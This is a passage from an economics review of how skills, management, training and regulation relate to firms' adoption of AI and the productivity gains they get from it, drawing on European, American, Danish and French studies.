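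A study of European industries by Cette and colleagues provides some evidence on these explanations. Their regressions remove anything that affects every industry in a country equally, which would normally include national laws, so they test whether a law matters more in the industries most exposed to it. Suppose that hotels replace staff more often than water companies do, and so are more exposed to dismissal rules. If hotels lag further behind water companies in AI use in countries with strict rules than in countries with lenient ones, the rules may be holding hotels back.

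Cette and colleagues found that strict hiring and firing rules were associated with less AI use in industries with high staff turnover. AI use was also lower where regulation limited competition among important suppliers, such as energy, communications and business services, and where digital industries were heavily regulated. They suggest that weak competition among suppliers makes AI more expensive to use and reduces the pressure to adopt it.

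As with IT skills, industries that had invested more in organisational capital before 2021 later used more AI. Because the investment came first, AI adoption between 2021 and 2025 cannot have caused it. The measure of IT skills combines employing specialists with training other staff, so it cannot show which of the two would help more.

The researchers remove national averages, which makes their results more credible but also discards most of the difference between, say, Finland and Romania. The results support the view that skills, organisation and regulation all affect adoption, but they don't show what share of the gap between countries each explains, so they can't be compared with the shares from the worker survey.

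Data protection rules are another possible explanation. Demirer cites his own research with colleagues, which found that European firms' use of IT fell by 20% relative to American firms' after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Companies have also delayed many AI features in Europe because of regulation. Regulation could help explain why Europe as a whole is behind the United States, but it is less useful for explaining gaps within the EU, where the same rules apply to everyone. In 2025, more than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden used AI, compared with fewer than 10% in Greece, Poland and Romania.

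### Poorer countries

Most of this evidence comes from rich countries, though the firm surveys that Bick and colleagues used also cover a few middle-income ones. Fewer than 10% of firms in Turkey used AI for any purpose in 2025, and fewer than 1% of firms in Serbia used it in production. Across the European countries in the data, the standard deviation of adoption rates doubled from 4.9 percentage points in 2021 to 10 in 2025. But average adoption in the EU rose faster, from 8% to 20%, so the spread narrowed slightly relative to the average.

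In the Brookings podcast, Alexander Bick said that lagging countries should eventually catch up if AI spreads as earlier technologies did. However, he was comparing countries with output above $20,000 per person, after adjusting for prices, so none was a low-income country. The poorer countries in that group tend to have both lower management scores and less AI use, and their lower incomes could contribute to both.

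Repeating the decomposition for a low-income country would not solve this. The method predicts how a workforce would use AI if its members behaved like similar Americans. Few Americans in the survey are similar enough for a meaningful prediction about a country where most people farm small plots or work for themselves. Comparing better- and worse-managed firms within such a country would be more informative, because they would at least share laws, electricity supply and internet connections.

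## Does training workers increase AI use and its payoff?

A firm can train its staff to use an AI tool, for example by showing them how to write instructions and check the answers. It can also train them in a subject such as accounting, which may help them judge what the tool produces. Either kind of training might lead more employees to use AI or raise the output of those who already do. The best data on AI training cover AI use and the benefits workers report, while the main study of output counts training in any subject.

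Training is not a precondition for using AI, since use has grown quickly without training keeping up. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI use is up, but worker training is falling behind* (2026) describes a survey of 49,364 workers in 48 countries and regions by the accounting firm PwC. The share using AI at work rose by 10 percentage points in a year to 64%, while the share who said they had access to the learning resources they needed fell from 59% to 51%. This fall may partly reflect higher expectations among new users.

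### Encouragement and training in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Workers reported whether their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, provided a company chatbot or offered training. The table compares workers of similar age, gender and experience in the same occupation.

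| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 41% |
| Company chatbot only | 57% |
| Training only | 69% |
| Encouragement only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

In Denmark, workers whose employer offered only training were 28 percentage points more likely to have used a chatbot at work at least once than those whose employer did nothing. This looks more favourable to training than the seven-country worker survey, in which training did not predict use once the researchers accounted for encouragement and tools. But a workshop in which everybody typed one question would raise the Danish figure, even if nobody opened the chatbot again. Daily use, a more informative measure, was 7% where employers did nothing, 18% where they only encouraged use and 28% where they did all three.

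The figures in the table give little support to the idea that the three measures complement each other. Humlum and Vestergaard consider complementarity consistent with their finding that use is highest when employers combine all three. Separately, the measures are associated with increases of 16, 28 and 35 percentage points, which add up to 79, but together they are associated with an increase of only 52. Adding the increases is an unfair test because use cannot exceed 100%. Multiplying the odds allows for this limit, and predicts that about 95% of workers with all three measures would have used a chatbot if each measure worked independently of the others, compared with the actual figure of 93%.

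Users whose employers encouraged them to use AI also reported larger benefits, including time savings, quality and creativity. Where employers did all three, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Users who received training without encouragement reported smaller gains. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that such courses aim to prevent misuse rather than raise productivity. They found that trained workers were especially likely to have new tasks in AI ethics and compliance.

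The average gain per user can also fall while the total gain rises. Suppose 40 of a firm's 100 workers use a chatbot and each saves 30 minutes a day. After training, another 30 start using it and save 10 minutes each. The average saving per user falls from 30 minutes to about 21, but the total rises from 1,200 minutes to 1,500. Humlum and Vestergaard point out this kind of selection but do not try to separate it from the effect on each user. It probably doesn't explain why training looks worse than encouragement, though, because encouragement was associated with even more new users and still with larger reported gains.

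The researchers call these comparisons descriptive, since employers chose what to offer. The results were similar when they controlled for the firm's age, size and productivity and for the worker's tasks, and when they used co-workers' reports of the employer's policy. The co-worker check makes it less likely that keen users just noticed the policy more. None of these checks measures management, so well-run workplaces may have offered more training and also had staff who were readier to try new tools.

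There is no sign so far that AI use has raised pay. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 2% from chatbot use on earnings or hours. They also found no change in employment or total wages at workplaces that combined encouragement, a company chatbot and training. This is weak evidence about output, because a firm can produce more without paying more. They could not check whether output had risen because they had firms' accounts only up to 2022. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent at least some of the saved time on other work.

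### Trials of AI training

A randomised trial could show whether training causes the difference, but only if trained and untrained people have the same tool. Several trials that might seem to test training do not make this comparison. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, 2025) reports a six-month experiment that gave randomly chosen workers at 66 large firms access to Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The experiment tested the effect of access, and workers had to discover for themselves which parts of their jobs Copilot could help with. Humlum and Vestergaard cite its finding that take-up of the same offer depended heavily on which firm people worked for. Training may partly explain this, as may encouragement or the kind of work each firm does. Sadun lists the experiment in the slides *Management and Reskilling in the Age of GenAI* as evidence that AI has had a limited impact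 on how people work.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) recruited members of online survey panels for an experimental session of about 20 minutes. Participants who received an AI assistant also completed a tutorial on using it, so any advantage they had over those without the assistant could be due to either the assistant or the tutorial. Separating the two effects would require another group that received the assistant but no tutorial.

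*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training workers to use the same AI tool. The researchers, all at Microsoft, worked with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap during a one-day training event. Everyone had Copilot. One group received basic training in its interface, its capabilities and how to phrase a request. The other learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" or a smart intern rather than a search engine, and practised improving its answers over several rounds. Each employee then wrote a response to worries that colleagues and customers were likely to have about AI, such as privacy and job losses.

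Thought-partner training was associated with higher scores among the best documents, but this does not mean the typical employee wrote a better one. There are also several reasons to doubt that the training caused even this difference. The basic group came in the morning and the thought-partner group in the afternoon, so the time of day could have affected their work. The analysis covered only 210 individual documents. If struggling employees were more likely to give up in one group, its remaining documents would make it look better. Another AI model graded the work, and the result was sensitive to document length. Farach and colleagues acknowledge all of these problems.

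The groups had also worked differently earlier in the session, when pairs of employees had up to 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI. Pairs in the basic group worked however they liked. Those in the thought-partner group had to meet by video, talk the plan through and ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript. The thought-partner pairs produced far fewer documents, and the quality was lower. Afterwards, their beliefs about AI improved more than the basic group's, but Farach and colleagues think they were probably recovering from a frustrating first task rather than responding to the training.

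Most of the employees never carried out the procedure. Of the 165 whom the researchers could classify, only 37 met their partner online and used Copilot together. Another 51 met but did not use Copilot together, and 77 were unable to meet. The procedure might be more effective when the technology works. But a firm that requires such a procedure still has to get people into the same meeting, so the failure is relevant to employers even if the idea is sound.

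Because every employee received some training, the Gap trial cannot show whether training is better than no training. It measured quality, experience and beliefs on the day, but not working speed or whether people used Copilot more in the following months.

A trial with university students tested ChatGPT with and without guidance. According to the review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), University of Nottingham researchers randomly assigned 572 students to three groups to learn some Esperanto. After a 15-minute lesson, they practised for about 20 minutes. One group could only browse the web, another could also use ChatGPT freely, and the third had ChatGPT with brief written advice on using it to learn. In a test without AI, students who had ChatGPT without advice scored 0.04 standard deviations higher than the browsing group, and those who had it with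 advice scored 0.12 lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The advice therefore brought no detectable benefit. But a page of advice is much less than a course, and the test measured what students remembered, whereas an employer may care only about the work people produce with AI. A course on learning from AI may need different content from one on working faster with it.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) argues that how much employees gain from access to AI depends on their skill in writing precise requests, checking the answers and refining them over several rounds. This suggests that the right training might help, and the thought-partner course taught similar skills. However, people who are good at questioning a chatbot may be curious or careful in ways that a short course cannot teach.

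### Training and productivity in European firms

Training can raise output without AI. *Who benefits from firm-sponsored training?*, a review of earlier research, concluded that training makes firms more productive and innovative, and that it can complement investment in computers and organisation. *The effects of investment in education and training on productivity growth* (2026) used data on 17 industries in 28 countries from 2010 to 2021 and found that labour productivity grew faster where businesses invested in training. *Training smarter*, a study of UK firms from 2011 to 2019, found that the intensity of training mattered more than the share of workers who received it. A firm that trains its staff and uses AI may therefore do well even if neither makes the other more effective.

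*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimated this interaction with the European Investment Bank's annual survey, which covers about 12,000 firms in the EU and 800 in the United States. It pooled answers from 2019 to 2024 and measured labour productivity as turnover per employee. AI users were about 16% more productive than other firms of similar size and age in the same country, sector and year. Controlling for investment, profitability, debt and total assets reduced the difference to 2.8%.

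Selection could still explain that 2.8%, so the researchers replaced each EU firm's own AI use with a prediction based on US firms. For each EU firm, they found the five most similar US firms in the same sector and size class. They judged similarity by investment per employee, whether the firm had issued bonds or shares, whether it innovated, and whether it had a formal system for tracking key performance indicators. If at least three of the five US firms used AI, the EU firm counted as a predicted AI user. Predicted users were 4.1% more productive than predicted non-users, after the same controls.

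The estimate has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 8%. When the researchers used value added instead of turnover, the effect was 3.4% and significant only at the 10% level. They found no effect on employment and concluded that AI raised output per worker rather than replacing workers.

| Employees | Estimated effect on labour productivity | Significance |
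|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | −5.9% | Not significant |
| 10–49 | −4.1% | Not significant |
| 50–249 | +4.0% | 10% level |
| 250 or more | +7.9% | 1% level |

The productivity gains were concentrated in medium and large firms. The estimates for small firms are negative but too imprecise to show that AI harms them. The gap in estimated gains between firms with 10 to 49 employees and those with at least 250 is about 2.3 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that larger firms can better absorb the cost of fitting AI into their work and have more of the data and technical staff it needs.

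To test whether training matters, they allowed the effect of AI to vary with what each firm invested in training, as a percentage of its total assets:

effect of AI = 3.5% + 5.9% × training investment.

The estimated effect of AI on productivity is 3.5% for a firm that invests nothing in training. For a firm that invests 1% of its assets in training, it is 3.5% + (5.9% × 1) = 9.4%. The 5.9% is the interaction effect, reported in the study as 0.059. The next table also includes the estimated benefit of training without AI, and compares each firm's productivity with that of a firm with neither AI nor training.

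| | No training investment | Training investment of 1% of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted not to use AI | 0 | +1.9% |
| Predicted to use AI | +3.5% | +11.3% |

If the estimates are taken at face value, training and AI are complements. It is less clear whether firms need training to gain from AI. The 3.5% is not significantly different from zero, so the data are consistent with firms without training gaining nothing from AI, but also with them gaining more than the average firm.

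#### How much training is 1% of assets?

Few firms are likely to invest 1% of their assets in training. The typical AI user in the study had a turnover of about €180,000 and invested about €6,600 per employee, converted from the reported logarithms. If its assets were worth one year's turnover, 1% of them would be €1,800 per employee, more than a quarter of its total investment. If it put a tenth of its investment into training, that would be about 0.37% of its assets, and the estimated effect of AI would be 5.7% rather than 9.4%. A firm with more buildings and machinery per worker would have to spend more per worker to reach 1%.

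The interaction effect has a 95% range of roughly 1% to 11%, and this may be too narrow. For their main result, Aldasoro and colleagues repeated the matching 500 times with different samples of US firms, to allow for the small number of US firms in the survey. This gave a standard error of 0.019, compared with 0.015 in a version that appears to use a simpler method. They used the simpler method for the interaction effect. If its standard error rose by a similar proportion, the effect would be significant only at the 10% level.

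Investment in software and data also raised the estimated effect of AI, by 2.4 percentage points for each 1% of assets. Investment in organisation and business processes raised it by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The range around that estimate includes 2.4, so the study does not show that reorganising work matters less. Spending is also a poor measure of reorganisation, because a change such as letting insurance handlers approve small claims themselves may cost almost nothing.

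The result for land and buildings is more puzzling, since they raised the estimated effect by a statistically significant 0.7 points. Some firms may have built warehouses suited to automation, but the estimate may also reflect that firms with money to expand tend to do better in general. The same could be true of firms with money to train.

#### What the predictions measure

Using American firms is meant to remove selection, since their decisions about AI cannot depend on how well a particular European firm is run. But the researchers matched the European firm with American firms that were similar, including in how they were run, so some selection remains.

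If two Belgian furniture makers are the same size and neither uses AI, but only one monitors its performance against key indicators, the matching will tend to pair that one with American firms that also monitor their performance. Those American firms were about 12 percentage points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar ones, so the Belgian firm that monitors its performance is more likely to count as a predicted AI user. If monitoring makes it more productive, the analysis will attribute the difference to AI.

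Controlling for the monitoring system would reduce this problem, but the productivity regression does not appear to control for it or for innovation, whose omission could mislead in the same way. Adding both might leave little variation in predicted AI use to study, because the regression already compares firms in the same sector and size group, and the matching characteristics account for much of the remaining difference between predicted users and non-users. The 4.1% may therefore be partly an effect of AI and partly an effect of good management, innovation and investment.

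The size of the 4.1% productivity gap also needs careful interpretation, because it compares predicted rather than actual AI users with other firms. If predicted users were only 20 percentage points more likely than other firms to use AI, the gap would imply that AI raised productivity by about 20% at each firm that actually used it. That would be implausibly large for firms that may use AI in only one part of the business. The 4.1% is a good estimate of AI's effect only if the predictions are nearly always right and the two groups don't otherwise differ.

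AI is a broad category here too. The survey question covered "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" together, and its description included robotic process automation, software that carries out repetitive office tasks. A retailer that only analysed its sales records could have answered yes. Much of the data also predates ChatGPT, so the results provide little evidence about teaching staff to use a chatbot.

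The American data on training predict only AI use, not its payoff. Each European firm chose its own training budget, so firms that were already gaining from AI may have had more money for training, or may have trained staff because the AI project was going well. The training may also have had nothing to do with AI. Aldasoro and colleagues recommend teaching skills such as prompt engineering (writing effective instructions for AI), but they did not test whether this helps.

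### Why better-managed firms train more

Management may also explain the training result. *The Role of Organization in Firm-Sponsored Training* (Deming, Sadun and Stanton, 2026) combined survey evidence with an economic model of why training pays off more in some firms. It found that better-managed firms were more likely to train their employees, even within the same industries and labour markets, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Employee training depends on how a company organizes work*. If good management raises the return to AI, firms that train more would gain more from AI even if the courses taught nothing useful.

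Ma, Nakab and Vidart (2025), in *Who Pays for Training?*, discuss the economist Gary Becker's argument that firms have little reason to pay for skills that are useful elsewhere. This argument has long made it a puzzle why firms pay for training at all. Suppose a course costs €1,000 and makes an employee's work worth €3,000 a year more at any firm. Competitors will offer her up to €3,000 a year more, so her employer must match that or lose her. Either way, it never recovers the €1,000, so it may not train her even though the course is worth far more than it costs. She could pay for it herself, but she may lack the savings or doubt that the course is any good.

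In practice, firms pay most of the cost of the training they sponsor. One reason is that workers cannot change jobs as easily as Becker assumed. If competitors can't tell what an employee has learned, they may offer her only €1,000 more, which leaves her employer with €2,000 a year of the gain from training.

Deming and colleagues add that a general skill can be worth more at one firm than at others because of how that firm organises work. Suppose the employee learned to resolve billing disputes. At her own firm she may settle them herself, so the skill is worth €3,000 a year. At a competitor where a supervisor must approve every refund, it is worth only €1,200. Her employer can keep her by paying €1,200 more, and so gains €1,800 a year from a course that cost €1,000. The competitor would lose money on the same course. A badly managed firm may therefore be sensible not to train, given how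 it works, and a subsidy for courses would not fix its management.

Part of the benefit in this account goes to managers, who can spend their time on harder decisions when employees solve more problems themselves. Espinosa and Stanton (2022), in *Training, Communications Patterns, and Spillovers Inside Organizations*, found strong evidence of this in a Colombian government agency that randomly chose which frontline workers to train. The trained workers produced more and asked for less help, which raised their bosses' output. Rand (2026), in *Why Employee Training Pays Off for Companies Twice*, reports that the managers' extra time made up nearly half of total benefit, and that training also improved retention. An employer that counted only the trainees' output would have missed the managers' gains and might have trained too few people, even if it had no fear of losing them.

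The training in Colombia was not about AI, but the same effect is plausible where staff would otherwise pass doubtful AI output to a supervisor. As Nordqvist notes, survey evidence like that of Deming and colleagues cannot establish whether improving management leads firms to train more. Managers do seem to affect who takes the training a firm already offers. Diaz, Neyra Nazarrett and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Firms*, studied a car manufacturer, a restaurant chain and a retailer, and found that more employees took part when their middle managers engaged with them and emphasised their development.

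The fear that trained workers will leave probably matters more for AI skills that are expensive to teach. Training an accountant for a year to become a data engineer is expensive, and other firms will want to hire her. A two-hour chatbot course also teaches a portable skill, but an employer loses little if she takes it elsewhere. Yet in Denmark, only 39% of the employers that encouraged chatbot use offered training in it. Perhaps the others thought chatbots were easy enough to learn without a course, or didn't know what to teach.

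AI may also change how much firms train. If AI takes over the routine tasks that new recruits learn from, the firms that benefit most from it may be the ones that cut training most. A survey would then show large gains at firms with little training and understate how much training helps.

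## Do firms with stronger skills and management gain more after adopting AI?

A few studies find that AI raises productivity more at firms with good data, strong management practices or more investment in training. Most firm-level studies only compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, which shows at best how much AI adds on average. The average gain also seems small so far, which makes differences between firms hard to detect.

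### What executives have noticed

In the four-country survey for *Firm Data on AI*, executives at 89% of firms reported that AI had not changed productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. The average reported productivity gain was 0.29%. Both productivity figures include firms that do not use AI. If AI had no effect on those firms, about one in six firms using AI reported an effect on productivity.

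Executives expected more from the next three years, with an average gain of 1.4%. The figure was 2.3% in the United States, 1.9% in the UK and 0.9% in both Germany and Australia. These averages depend heavily on the few executives who expected large gains. Executives chose from broad bands, and the researchers counted a gain of less than 5% as 2.5% and any larger gain as 7.5%. The 12% who chose the top band contribute 0.9 points of the 1.4%. If they actually expected a gain of 15%, the overall average would be 2.3%.

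In the UK, executives at larger and higher-paying firms expected larger gains from AI, even compared with others in the same industry. High pay often indicates skilled workers, so this is consistent with skills complementing AI, but high pay may also indicate that a firm has more office work for AI to speed up. Yotzov and colleagues show that the executives forecast their firms' sales well a year ahead. This is weaker evidence that they can judge AI's effect, because they eventually see actual sales but never what sales would have been without AI. In their June 2026 slides, the researchers planned another survey wave for May to July, adding Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea.

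Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American finance executives in late 2025 and measured AI's effect on productivity in two ways. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much it had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the percentage change in employment from the percentage change in revenue. If AI raised revenue by 1% and cut employment by 0.2%, for example, the implied productivity gain is 1.2%.

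The implied gain averaged 0.6% in 2025, and executives' forecasts implied 1.8% for 2026. Their direct answers for 2025 were much higher, averaging about 1.7% at firms with fewer than 500 employees and 2.1% at larger ones. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue takes time to catch up, because staff may work faster before the firm sells more. They point out that the direct answers for 2025 are close to the implied gains for 2026, which would fit a delay of about a year. But the 2026 figures come from the same executives' forecasts, so the similarity could also arise because executives overrate AI in both answers.

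The American survey also provides a rough test of whether skills and management matter, because executives rated several reasons for investing in AI. Firms that put a high priority on developing products had implied gains 0.8 percentage points larger than other firms in 2025, and expected gains 1.2 points larger in 2026. The results for reaching or serving customers were similar. Firms that put a high priority on developing their workforce gained no more than others. The estimated differences were −0.2 points for 2025 and −0.6 for 2026, and their 95% ranges exclude an advantage of more than about 0.4 points. Firms that wanted better decisions and management also gained no more than others.

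However, a firm's reasons for buying AI don't reliably show how skilled or well managed it already is. A firm that hopes AI will develop its workforce may have a weak workforce, and a well-managed firm may see little need for AI to improve its decisions. These results are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that AI quickly builds skills or management than against the idea that firms already strong in both gain more from it.

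How much a firm uses AI may matter too. Cyprus Mail's *Generative AI adoption surges among French mid sized companies* (2026) describes a survey of 534 heads of French mid-sized companies by the state-backed bank Bpifrance. In the survey, 77% said their firm used generative AI, but only 17% of those reported time savings. Productivity gains were more common among regular users (23%) than occasional ones (12%). Regular use may produce the gains, or firms may keep using a tool because it already helps them. Among the American firms, spending more on AI made only a modest difference once a firm had invested at all.

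In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on aggregate American productivity so far. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

### How much of adopters' advantage comes from AI?

More productive firms are more likely to adopt AI in several of these surveys, so a productivity gap between users and non-users may have existed before AI arrived. *Artificial intelligence, complementary assets and productivity* (Calvino and Fontanelli, 2023) examines how much that gap shrinks in a fairer comparison. It uses the French survey of about 9,000 firms with at least ten employees to relate AI use in 2018 to value added per employee in 2019.

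The first column of figures in the table compares firms of similar size and age in the same industry and region. The second also allows for whether the firm employed IT specialists, trained other staff in IT and had fast broadband, for how many other digital technologies it used, and for its productivity in 2011, before AI was common. (Firms founded later enter with their productivity at birth.)

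| Productivity advantage over other firms | Similar size, age, industry and region | Also similar IT resources and earlier productivity |
|---|---|---|
| All AI users | +4.8% (10% level) | +2.7% (not significant) |
| Firms that bought AI | +4.6% (not significant) | +2.2% (not significant) |
| Firms that developed AI | +13.3% (1% level) | +11.2% (5% level) |

For AI users as a whole, the advantage fell by nearly half, to 2.7%. Calvino and Fontanelli conclude that it mostly reflects selection, since productive firms with good digital resources were the ones that took up AI. The result is uncertain, though, because the 95% range runs from about −3% to +8.5%, which is compatible with no gain or quite a large one. The researchers also added all the extra controls at once, so it isn't possible to say how much of the fall was due to skills, broadband or earlier productivity.

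The controls may also remove some of AI's real effect. The survey measured IT specialists and training in the same year as AI use. If a firm hired a specialist because it was introducing AI, and the two together raised its output, the regression may attribute part of AI's gain to the specialist.

#### Firms that developed their own AI

Firms that develop AI kept most of their advantage. One explanation is that they have more skilled staff and can fit AI to their own work. The controls would not fully account for differences in skill, because they record only whether a firm has any IT specialists, so a bank with one programmer counts the same as a bank with two hundred. The 11.2% may therefore include the ordinary benefit of a large and talented IT department.

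Developers might also look productive because they sell AI to others. Calvino and Fontanelli tried to rule this out by separating firms that only developed AI, which are more likely to sell it, from firms that both developed and bought it. Firms that did both were about 16% more productive than firms without AI (significant only at the 10% level), while those that only developed it were about 6% more productive (not significant). This difference would suggest that the gain comes from using AI rather than selling it, but by a rough calculation it is about the size of its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. Even the 9-point gap between developers and buyers in the table is only about 1.4 times its standard error.

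The researchers also tried to account for selection by modelling each firm's decision to develop AI alongside its productivity, using the share of IT workers in its detailed industry in 2011 to help predict the decision. They estimated a productivity gain of about 18%, significant at the 10% level. This method assumes that firms in IT-heavy industries had no other reason to become more productive by 2019, which is doubtful. For instance, cloud computing probably helped software firms more than television companies, which the analysis puts in the same broad sector.

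### A control for skills is not a test of skills

The French study controls for IT skills but doesn't test whether AI adds more where those skills are strong, because Calvino and Fontanelli don't estimate an interaction between AI and skills. Their average gain of 2.7% could mean either that AI added 2.7% at every firm that used it, or that it added 8% at the third of users with the best staff and nothing at the rest.

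The interaction is hard to estimate, which is one practical reason to leave it out. The standard error of the 2.7% is 2.8 percentage points, so a gain would need to be about 5.5% to be significant at the usual level. Suppose half the firms had strong skills and the researchers estimated AI's effect separately in each half. Each estimate would be less precise because it used fewer firms, and the standard error of the difference between them would be about twice the original, or 5.6 points. AI would then have to add about 11 points more at skilled firms for the difference to be significant. If AI's average effect is 1% or 2%, as executives' estimates suggest, even a survey of 9,000 firms could miss a strong complementarity.

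### Studies that test a complement

*Jump Starting the AI Engine*, a seminar abstract, describes the most direct test of whether management matters. The study covers listed American companies and uses measures the researcher built of each firm's AI investment, data practices and management practices. It reports that AI raised productivity and market value at firms with intensive data or management practices, but had no effect distinguishable from zero at firms where those practices were weak.

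The theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern does not show that good management is a precondition, since AI may still have helped the weakly managed firms a little. Judging how much management matters requires comparing the two effects, and the abstract gives neither their sizes nor a test of the difference. The average results are also puzzling, because simple comparisons gave noisy estimates while an instrumental variable gave a large positive effect. Firms may turn to AI when they are struggling, which would hide its benefits in a simple comparison. The instrumental variable estimate may also reflect firms with unusually good uses for AI, or the instrument may have affected productivity other than through AI.

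The European study of training also estimated how the gains from AI varied with training, and found larger gains at firms that invested more in it. However, its measure of AI probably also captured some good management.

#### Is the technology ready for the firm's field?

Even firms with skilled workers and good managers may gain little from AI if it is not yet very useful in their line of business. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, give drug discovery as an example. They attribute the disappointing results of early attempts to use AI to scattered biological data and immature models rather than to a lack of ambition among drug companies. Once researchers had assembled large databases and developed better methods, the same kind of investment produced more.

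Zeng and colleagues measured this readiness with patents. Each patent carries codes for the technical fields it covers, and a field counts as more ready for AI when more of its patents also carry AI-related codes. In a simplified version, if 20% of medical imaging patents and 2% of textile machinery patents carry an AI code, a firm equally active in both fields has a readiness of 11%. They then scored listed Chinese firms from 2016 to 2022 on AI capability, using company disclosures, recruitment of AI staff and AI assets.

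Firms in fields that were readier for AI had more AI capability, which was associated with larger gains in revenue per employee, total factor productivity and new trademarks. The gains were limited in fields that were unprepared for AI or already obsolete. Zeng and colleagues also separated changes within a field from firms' moves into different fields, and found that changes within a field accounted for the result. This distinction matters because gains from moving into promising fields might simply have reflected good managers' choice of field.

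Some differences between firms that look like the effect of skill may instead reflect how ready each firm's field is for AI. Two equally capable firms may get different results because one makes medical scanners and the other makes looms. The two explanations overlap, though, because a field's readiness depends partly on having enough people who understand both the field and AI.

The result held when the study used local AI policies as an instrumental variable. But a city that promotes AI may also attract engineers, subsidise firms or improve its data infrastructure, any of which could raise productivity directly. The readiness measure also requires a firm to have patents, so it is of little use for studying hotels or accounting firms.

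#### Managers or IT specialists?

Alekseeva, Giné and colleagues (2020), in *AI Adoption and Firm Performance*, studied where in a company AI expertise is associated with better results. They measured AI adoption at listed American companies from 2010 to 2018 by the share of online job adverts that included AI skills, with separate measures for managers, IT staff and other occupations. They excluded companies in information and professional services, which often build AI for other firms. The share of companies seeking managers with AI skills rose from 4% to 22% over the period.

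Companies that increasingly sought managers with AI skills grew faster in sales and market value, and invested more in research and equipment. Increased demand for AI skills in IT staff had no robust link with any of these outcomes. Alekseeva and colleagues suggest that managers who understand AI choose better uses for it and can reorganise work around it.

The evidence on productivity is much weaker. Among 1,302 companies, those that sought more AI skills had faster growth in sales per employee over the whole period. That link disappeared in a year-to-year analysis of 4,868 companies, and neither analysis showed a link between AI and total factor productivity.

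The study also doesn't test whether a company gains more from AI specialists when its managers understand AI too. Instead, it compares AI skills in two kinds of job. It doesn't measure structured management practices either, so a manager counts as having AI expertise even if the company sets no targets and promotes people badly. Finally, the study relies on job adverts, which don't always lead to hires. Causation may also run the other way, since a retailer that is already growing quickly may create an AI division and advertise for someone to run it.

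### Why the results differ

The table sets these studies side by side.

| Study | Firms and period | Test of whether AI's effect varies | Result for productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvino and Fontanelli | French firms, 2018–2019 | By firm size, by sector, and by whether firms bought or developed AI | Clear advantage only for firms that developed AI |
| Alekseeva and colleagues | Listed US firms, 2010–2018 | None; compares AI skills by occupation | No robust gain |
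| *Jump Starting the AI Engine* | Listed US firms | By data and management practices | Gains where practices were intensive |
| Zeng and colleagues | Listed Chinese firms, 2016–2022 | By readiness of the firm's field | Larger gains in readier fields |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | EU firms, 2019–2024 | By investment, including training | Larger gains with more training |

Some of the disagreement arises because studies measure different outcomes. If a company uses AI to launch a product and its sales and staff both grow by 10%, a study of growth would find a gain, but a study of sales per employee would find no effect. Calvino and Fontanelli note that Babina and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), found that AI investment by listed American companies raised sales and employment through new products but had no effect on sales per worker or total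 factor productivity. If good managers mainly help a firm use AI to develop new products, a study of productivity could miss their contribution.

Studies of productivity also conflict. Czarnitzki and colleagues (2023) found a positive effect of AI among German firms, but research using the 2019 US business survey found no significant link. Both, like the French study, cover AI from before ChatGPT. The type of AI may explain part of the difference, since firms using AI may mostly develop it in one country's survey and mostly buy it in another's. In newer European data, Colajanni found the strongest links with labour productivity for image recognition and process automation. Firms build such systems into their operations, so these findings may not apply to chatbots, where most firm-level evidence is still executives' own estimates.

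Firm size is harder to interpret. In France, AI users with at least 250 employees had a larger productivity advantage than the smallest users, but the difference became small and statistically insignificant after controls for IT resources and earlier productivity. Size may therefore be a proxy for assets that large firms tend to have. Babina and colleagues found that AI's effect on growth increased with firm size, but *AI Trade and Firm Dynamics*, a briefing from the British trade research centre CITP, reports that the effect of AI-skilled workers on sales tapers off at very large firms.

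Both could be true if AI has a fixed cost. A forecasting system that costs €100,000 a year and saves 1% of sales pays for itself only at firms with sales above €10 million. Above that level, larger firms gain more until they have applied AI to its best uses. Subscriptions weaken this advantage because firms pay for each user, so small firms no longer need a large budget to start. In the American survey of finance executives, the typical small firm still expected to spend more per employee on AI in 2026, at $357 compared with $258 at large firms.

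A study's results also depend on how long it allows for gains to appear. Alekseeva and colleagues describe two organisations in Barcelona that used AI to predict demand. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* used it to decide how many copies to send to each stand, and cut costs and raised sales within a quarter. The football club FC Barcelona used it to predict attendance, but to benefit it also had to create a central market where members could resell their tickets, and to revise the legal rules. A study that measured results after a year would probably count the newspaper as a success and the club as a failure. The French survey doesn't record when firms started using AI, so it cannot separate those that have finished such a reorganisation from those that have just begun.

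## Why can productivity fall when a firm first adopts AI?

A firm that reorganises around AI may look less productive while it does so. Part of the reason is accounting, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, tend to benefit firms only after they have redesigned their work and retrained their staff. Accounts record the staff time this takes as a cost, but mostly don't count the new routines and skills as output.

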